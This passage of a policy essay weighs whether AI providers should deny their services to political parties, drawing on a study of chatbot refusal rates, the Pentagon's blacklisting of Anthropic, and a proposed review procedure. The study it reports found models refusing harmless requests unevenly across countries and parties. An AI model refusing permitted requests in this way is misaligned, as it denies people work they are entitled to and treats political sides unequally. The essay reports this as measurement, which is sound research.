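The results don't prove that governments shaped the models. The Board could not establish a cause, but suggests training data, safety training and company policy as possible ones. A written company policy cannot be the whole explanation, since two of Google's models behaved so differently. Taiwan is also an exception to the pattern. It has strong protection for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, mostly because of Anthropic's models. The models may have learned to avoid subjects that are contentious in their training data, whatever the local law.

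The researchers also used only a few direct prompts, and reached the models through cloud services with the extra filters off, so users of the consumer apps may see different behaviour. Some of the models are now old. The Board counted evasive answers as refusals, though its automated labels agreed with human judgement 97% of the time. A trust that Meta set up funds the Board, and Meta makes one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and Llama 4 Maverick did not do well.

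*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found a related effect in training data. In the study, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that this depended on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots, though they expect governments to try.

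The gap in refusal rates varied widely between models, which is the most useful result for a provider that wants to be fair to parties. GPT-5.2 refused often but almost equally, and two models refused nothing. Unequal treatment is therefore avoidable, and a company can measure it. The same design would work for parties, with a tester sending identical harmless requests in the names of 20 parties and publishing the refusal rate for each.

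### Governments that punish a provider's choices

The US government has already penalized a provider severely for restricting what one customer may do. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, with terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later demanded access for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. After the deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026) recounts. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

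The formal letters followed on 3 March, and Anthropic sued in two courts six days later. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

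Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she thought the law covered suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. By September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

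Anthropic complains that the Pentagon gave it no chance to respond before designating it a supply risk. It also argues, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A party that lost its Claude account without a hearing could make the same procedural complaint against Anthropic, although the consequences would be smaller and a private company has no constitutional duty to offer a hearing.

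In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He threatened a claim for deceptive business practices and demanded internal documents. Four months earlier the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. Republican politicians therefore demanded in the same year that companies suppress less and criticise less.

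The lawyers Platformer consulted thought Missouri's case had no merit. They relied on *NRA v Vullo* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the National Rifle Association, a gun lobby that said a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop serving it because of its politics. But the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek pointed out that the legal rule matters little if companies prefer to appease officials. None of the AI companies had publicly defended its right to let its chatbot criticise the president.

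### What a power to exclude parties would add

*Vullo* is the closest legal parallel to the danger a provider would face. A government that cannot ban its rival in court could ask the rival's suppliers to drop it. If the leading AI companies had a procedure for excluding parties, officials would know whom to ask. In Germany, such a request would bypass the party privilege. Where the courts are weak, the party might have no remedy.

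Providers that refuse no party also face pressure. The Pentagon objected to limits on use, and Missouri objected to a chatbot's answers. But a company that never judges parties can at least give every critic the same answer. Once it excludes one party, opponents can ask it to defend keeping each of the others. Governments could also punish an exclusion. If an American party that a provider had refused took office, it could call the provider an unreliable supplier, much as the Pentagon described Anthropic.

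The opposite argument is that clear rules make government pressure easier to resist. A company with a published criterion can tell an official to submit evidence like everyone else, and can publish the request. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies disclose how they respond to government demands about what their models produce, and the same practice would suit demands about customers. Disclosure would help against quiet requests, but it offers little protection from a government willing to blacklist a supplier in public. On balance, a power to exclude parties would probably attract more pressure than clear rules would deflect, though no provider has yet tried such a policy.

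### One criterion and four parties

A provider that judged parties by their aims would need a rule that it could apply to all of them. Suppose it adopted this one:

*We refuse a party whose programme, or whose leaders' repeated public statements, commit it to ending free elections, to taking equal political rights from a group of citizens, or to freeing the government from the control of independent courts. We also refuse a party that uses or endorses political violence.*

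Die Heimat, the far-right party formerly called the NPD, clearly falls under the rule. The constitutional court has ruled on its aims twice, so the provider would hardly need to exercise judgement.

The German Communist Party (DKP) is a lawful successor to the party that the court banned in 1956. In a statement published by ICP (2017), a communist press service, the DKP's chairman attacked the failure to ban the NPD and spoke of those who "defend this state and the existing rule of capital". Hostility to capitalism doesn't meet the criterion. A reviewer who wanted to exclude the DKP would argue that parties of its tradition ended free elections wherever they ruled and that it views East Germany favourably, while one who wanted to keep it would insist on its present programme. The provider has to use one method for both extremes, so if admiration for a past dictatorship counts against a far-right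 party, it must also count against a communist one.

The religious example is the Dutch Reformed Political Party (SGP), which has sat in parliament since 1922 and believes that the state should follow biblical law. It barred women from standing as its candidates until 2013. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the state had to act against this, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the party's complaint two years later. Read strictly, the second clause would have covered the SGP for most of its existence. Yet the party worked within parliament throughout, and few people in the Netherlands saw it as a danger to democracy. A looser reading, covering only plans to take rights away by law, would spare the SGP, but also any far-right party that merely kept naturalised citizens off its own lists.

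The Bavaria Party wants independence for Bavaria by peaceful means, which the criterion allows. Article 21 of the German constitution is stricter, because it also covers parties that seek to endanger the existence of the Federal Republic. A provider that copied the German text might therefore exclude a party that most democrats elsewhere would consider harmless. The separatist parties that governed Catalonia in 2017 are harder to classify, since they held an independence referendum that Spain's constitutional court had suspended. Reviewers would have to decide whether defying one court on one question amounts to freeing the government from judicial control. Their decision would also apply to a far-right government that ignored a single asylum ruling.

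The wording is neutral, but in three of the four cases the verdict depends on how the reviewer reads it. Reviewers who share the same politics may apply it more strictly to one side without noticing. A provider could test for this by giving reviewers of different political views the party programmes with names removed. The Oversight Board's reviewers checked each other in this way and scored 0.96 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. But they only had to decide whether a chatbot had refused, which is much easier than deciding what a party is committed to.

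Even accurate reviewers would wrongly exclude many parties, because anti-democratic parties are rare. Suppose a provider examines 1,500 parties worldwide, 30 of which meet the criterion, and its reviewers are right 95% of the time. They will correctly exclude about 28 parties and wrongly exclude about 74, so more than 70% of the exclusions will be mistakes. If a second team has to agree and makes its errors independently, there will be about 27 correct exclusions and 4 wrong ones. Real teams would share some blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller. The risk of wrongful exclusion is one reason a German party ban needs more than a bare majority of judges.

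### Excluding users is already routine

Supporters of refusal can reply that such safeguards are excessive. Providers close accounts every day for spam, fraud, hacking and other abuse, and nobody expects an independent panel to review the case before a company cuts off a scammer. Anthropic also excludes whole companies because of their owners. On this view, it is odd to give an extremist party a hearing when a chatbot user with no lawyers gets only an automated notice.

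The reply is right about conduct. A party that runs fake accounts should lose them as quickly as a marketing firm would, and it should have the same right to respond, which German judges already expected Facebook to grant in 2021. The reply is also right that ordinary users deserve better treatment than they often get. Farage's experience with a form letter was probably not unusual.

A provider can check a spammer's logs, but judging a party by its aims means predicting what it would do in government, which no log records. A mistake also affects the party's voters and rivals, and the provider may have its own interest in who wins.

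German election officials face a similar restraint. According to the Federal Returning Officer, electoral bodies do not check whether a party is constitutional and must follow the constitutional court, although committees in Lower Saxony did reject individual AfD candidates this year. If election officials may not judge a party's loyalty to the constitution, a software company needs a good reason to do so. Supporters of refusal can fairly answer that election officials control the only ballot, whereas each provider controls one product among several.

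### A procedure that a party could accept

A provider that still wanted to judge parties by their aims could borrow from both the German court and the mistakes at Coutts. A defensible procedure would contain at least these elements:

- a published criterion, with worked examples from different political traditions
- a public register of every government or party that asked for an exclusion
- a file of public evidence only, which the party receives in full and has six weeks to answer
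- a panel from outside the company, with members of different political views, that can exclude a party only by a two-thirds majority
- published reasons, which state whether commercial considerations played a part
- an appeal to different people, and an automatic end to the exclusion after two years
- a notice period long enough to export data and move to another supplier

Making the panel independent is the hardest part. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial model. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, separate trustees control the money, and the Board's decisions on individual posts bind the company. An AI company could copy this, but it would still write the panel's rules and pick its first members, so a party with good reason to distrust American technology companies would have reason to doubt the panel's independence.

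The panel also should not announce a case when it opens one. The German court considers even an application for a ban a serious interference with a party's right to compete equally, because the application publicly labels the party unconstitutional. A provider's announcement would have a similar but milder effect, so the provider should publish only the outcome. The case should also stay off the public register until then, since an early entry would reveal it.

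A company that trains frontier models could easily afford to have a panel decide these cases. Suppose seven panellists each spend five days on a case, two researchers each spend 20 days, and lawyers and translators spend 25 days between them. That makes 100 days of work, or $150,000 at $1,500 a day. Thirty cases a year would cost $4.5 million.

Delay is a more serious problem. A process that allows eight weeks to assemble a file, six for the party's answer, four for the decision and eight for an appeal takes half a year. A party could run an entire campaign with the provider's tools in that time. The provider could suspend the party earlier for misconduct, but not for its aims.

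Elections make this worse. German courts are most likely to intervene shortly before a vote, so a cautious provider would not close a party's accounts in the last three months of a campaign. A large German party contests about 18 state, federal and European elections in five years. If these three-month periods never overlapped, they would cover 54 of the 60 months. The provider would therefore have to protect only the branch that is campaigning, and explain to the national party why it could lose its accounts while its branch in Saxony-Anhalt kept them.
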